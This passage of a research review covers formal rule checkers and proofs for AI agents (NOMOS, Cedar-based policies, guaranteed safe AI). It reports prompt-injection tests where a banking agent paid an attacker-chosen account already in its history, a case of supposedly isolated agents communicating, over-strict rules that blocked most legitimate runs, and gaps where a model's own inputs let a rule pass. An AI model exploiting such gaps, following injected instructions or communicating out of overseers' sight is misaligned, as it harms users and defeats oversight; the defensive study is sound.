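*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures how often the drafts are defective. Its compiler has a language model extract rules from a policy, then checks each rule against the definitions of the tools. It had to repair or reject 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. These checks need no theorem prover, but they mostly catch rules that cannot work, and a rule that works can still misstate the policy. To find some of those errors, Yu and colleagues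 replay the rules over recorded runs of an unrestricted agent. During development, this exposed a rule that refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs that had completed their tasks.

With the final rules in force, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that change data in the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. Yu and colleagues counted violations against a reference encoding of the policy rather than against their own compiled rules, so these rates are more informative than Soteria's zero. They still depend on how one reads the policy, which requires the airline's agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. If one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, the unrestricted agent's violation rate is 36.8% instead of 66.3% for the same calls.

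An exact translation may be too much to ask for. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, aim for a formula that can be wrong in only one direction. A rule to be enforced must be *sufficient*, which means that P ⊆ I. It may be too strict, but it may not let a violation through. Their example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", which a language model might translate in several ways:

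- Both sides must present certificates (mutual TLS), and the request must carry a signed token that authorises payments.
- Both sides must present certificates, and the request must come from an approved network address.
- Both sides must present certificates.
- The request must carry credentials of any kind.

A solver determines which formulas imply others. The search starts with the strictest formulas that a language model accepts as sufficient and moves towards weaker ones. At each step, the model judges only the cases that the weaker formula adds. To move from the first formula to the third, it has to decide whether requests with certificates but no payment token still count as authenticated in this context. A wrong no leaves the rule stricter than necessary, so only a wrong yes can admit a violation.

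This method never chose an unsafe formula in 20 cloud-security cases judged by experts. Taking the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in 5 of those cases, and letting a language model pick the most consistent one did so in 2. Asking the same model about whole formulas instead of differences led to an unsafe choice in 5 cases and the rejection of every candidate in another 6. With no failures in only 20 cases, the 95% interval for the method's failure rate extends up to 17%. Acar and Goldweber ran the method on 152 further statements and confirmed 3 unsafe choices. They inspected only the cases that an automatic judge had flagged, so they may have missed others.

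### What the rules cannot express

A checker can enforce only what its language can describe and what it can observe. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates a policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had written checks for 23 of those rules by hand. The new translation covers more of the policy and uses Cedar, a language for access rules developed by Amazon Web Services. Cedar can block a tool call but cannot control conversation, so an agent that gives a patient bad advice in a chat breaks no Cedar rule. Cedar also does not record earlier calls, so by itself it cannot require one call to come before another.

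*PolicyGuard* (2026) states that if the same call is right after one history and wrong after another, any checker that ignores the history must get one of the two cases wrong. Its own checker reads the whole conversation but is another language model, so it offers no formal guarantee.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary, harmless tasks, and their rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs that tried to change a record. They report this figure as a measure of how much the rules block, not as an error rate. The rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. Mondl and colleagues interpret the high figure as a sign of broad coverage, though a single rule that refused every change would have blocked all 259 runs. They didn't test whether an agent could still do its job under the rules.

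Attackers can also aim for harm that the rules permit. Yu and colleagues tested a banking agent against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the agent reads. One of their rules allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. In 288 tests, this rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of them the agent sent the injected payment to someone already in the history. In a separate travel test, one attack needed only to make the agent produce certain text, without calling a tool.

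Companies can already buy checkers of this kind. AWS released one for general use in March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An administrator describes the rules in plain language, a language model translates them into Cedar, and a gateway checks each call before it reaches a tool. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a solver also looks for logical mistakes, such as a rule that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. The solver would not catch a refund limit of $5,000 that the administrator meant to be $500, because both limits are logically consistent.

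One of AWS's example rules denies bulk discounts on limited-edition products. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the language model cannot alter, but the list of product types comes from the model's own call. If the model leaves "limited edition" off the list, the rule allows the discount, and the customer wrongly receives it unless the discount tool independently looks up the product. Neither AWS page gives error rates.

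### The code around the checker

Even if the rule is right and the checker applies it correctly, the guarantee depends on other software. Soteria's proofs assume that each tool works as described. If the tool that looks up flown flights reads an outdated database, the agent can follow every rule and still cancel a trip that the passenger has partly taken. The monitor stops a run when a result contradicts the tool's description, but a wrong "true" can still fit that description. An answer can also become outdated before the agent acts on it, as when a user withdraws permission for a payment between the check and the payment.

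A gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. An agent that can also run programs or open network connections might reach a tool directly, so the engineer has to check that no other route exists. The absence of other routes is an assumption about the environment, and such assumptions can be wrong without anyone noticing. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents assumed to be isolated had been communicating.

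Formally verified software has failed in similar places before. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. They came from false assumptions about other parts of the systems, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and also from errors in specifications and verification tools. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists places where a mistake could still cause CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, to produce wrong machine code. These include the mathematical models of the source and target languages and the compiler's calls to outside algorithms.

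The protocols held up in this record, which supports using verification for the parts it covers. The record also helps engineers decide where to test. For neural networks, George and colleagues point to ordinary programming errors at these boundaries, such as a mask that hides the wrong part of the input.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The checkers above make claims about calls. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. Their proposal has three parts:

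- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a *specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

In the notation used here, the world model and the AI system together define M, the specification defines P, and the verifier proves M ⊆ P. The proposal also allows weaker results, such as a proven upper bound on the probability of harm. Whether D ⊆ M holds remains an empirical question in every version.

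Andrew Dickson objects that nobody can build a good enough world model for the most serious dangers. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, we would have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell. The model would also need accurate starting data, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson illustrates what verification does achieve with the Mars lander that delivered the Perseverance rover. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely.

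Supporters of the approach gave three main replies in the discussion that followed. They fare differently against the evidence.

**Designing systems to be verifiable.** Steve Omohundro, who has made a related proposal with Max Tegmark, answers that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems if engineers build new ones with a proof in mind. This has worked for software. Soteria's plans have no loops, and Cedar leaves out loops and memory so that a solver can analyse every rule. Trainify did something similar for neural controllers by giving the network boxes of states instead of exact states. These restrictions make a system less capable, as Cedar's lack of memory shows. Good design also doesn't help with things the designer can't control, such as a patient's reaction to a drug.

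Omohundro also suggests formalising the rules that engineers use for structures such as bridges, so that a computer can check new designs against them. Another participant objected that those rules work because bridge builders want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still fails. The objection seems right to the extent that the rules are incomplete. A similar problem arises when the optimizer picks the route whose risk the model most understates.

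**A guarantee can limit the probability of failure instead of promising zero failures.** Peper and colleagues' work on vision systems has all three parts of the proposal on a small scale: a model learned from data, a goal, and a model checker that proves a minimum chance of success. But its guarantee no longer applies once the sensor errors change. Dickson adds that a small probability of failure is not very reassuring when someone is trying to cause a failure. If each attempt to misuse a DNA machine independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. An attacker can also choose inputs unlike those in the data. Probability limits therefore suit sensor noise and ordinary traffic much better than they suit sabotage.

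One reply to Dickson is to restrict the domain, since supporters want to solve an easier problem than the one Dickson attacks. A DNA machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authorised body. The proof would then cover only the signature check and the hardware that enforces it, and would need no model of the human body. The rule checkers for agents are evidence that this can work, because they also check whether an action is permitted instead of predicting its consequences. But someone still has to decide which sequences to sign, and the proof would remain correct even if a committee signed a dangerous sequence and the machine made it.

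The hardware must also match its model. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that treats memory as ideal digital storage does not account for this attack. Dickson makes the related point that buyers have no easy way to tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof.

Restricting the domain is probably the most useful of the three replies, and most of what researchers have built since 2024 takes this approach. The agent checkers govern a fixed list of tools, and the physical proofs cover a car, a train or a pendulum. These are working examples of parts of the proposal, but they are far from a model of how an AI system's actions affect society. The evidence so far favours Dickson on unrestricted claims about the physical world.

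### When AI systems write the proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models of the world. AI systems now write large machine-checked proofs, including proofs about physical systems. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Prebet and colleagues used for their highway work. The language model proposes a proof, the prover reports where it fails, and the language model summarises the lessons from that attempt before trying again. The combined system proved all five test problems, including a train with air brakes and a nuclear plant's cooling system. The prover's own automation solved none of them, and a version of the system that kept the full history of failed attempts, without summaries, solved two.

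A human expert needed three days for the cooling system, while the language model had a budget of $24 and eight runs per problem. For four of the five problems, the language-model system also found a control envelope, a task that a person must do in VerSAILLE. Nobody has to trust the language model for this, because the prover checks each step. George and colleagues apply the same principle to neural networks, with a framework that checks certificates from outside verifiers.

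One of the five problems shows what such a proof leaves open. A forest department must keep a prey population x and a predator population y above set minimums forever. It can release animals only at unpredictable intervals. Between releases, the populations follow

x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy.

If x = g/d and y = a/b, both rates of change are zero. The department therefore brings the populations up to these values at the first opportunity, and they stay there however long the next interval lasts. This works because the theorem assumes that neither population starts above its balance value. GPT-5 turned the idea into a 49-line proof script that the prover accepted.

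The model lets the department release any non-negative number of animals, including fractions. Suppose the balance value for predators is 50.4 and the forest has 48. Under the strategy in the proof, the department must then release 2.4 predators. The theorem also allows each minimum to equal its balance value. In that case, releasing two predators leaves them below their minimum, and releasing three makes the prey decline below theirs. The strategy has no margin for error, like the robot that stops exactly at the wall. The department would also have to know a, b, d and g exactly. Real forests also have diseases, droughts and hunters.

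Proofs that take little work to produce can help with part of this problem. An engineer could ask for a new proof that counts animals in whole numbers and allows for counting errors, or verify more of the code around a checker and repeat the proof after every update. Engineers had a strong reason to keep models simple when a proof took an expert several days, but that reason is now much weaker.

Writing a proof faster does not show that the equations fit the forest or that the theorem states what people want. Checking the equations takes measurements. The theorem may be more likely to miss what people want if one AI system writes both it and its proof, because a weak theorem is easier to prove. A proof checker would accept a valid proof that an envelope is safe even if the envelope permits no action. Someone still has to read the theorem, try it on cases where the right answer is known, and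 check that the system can do its job within the envelope.
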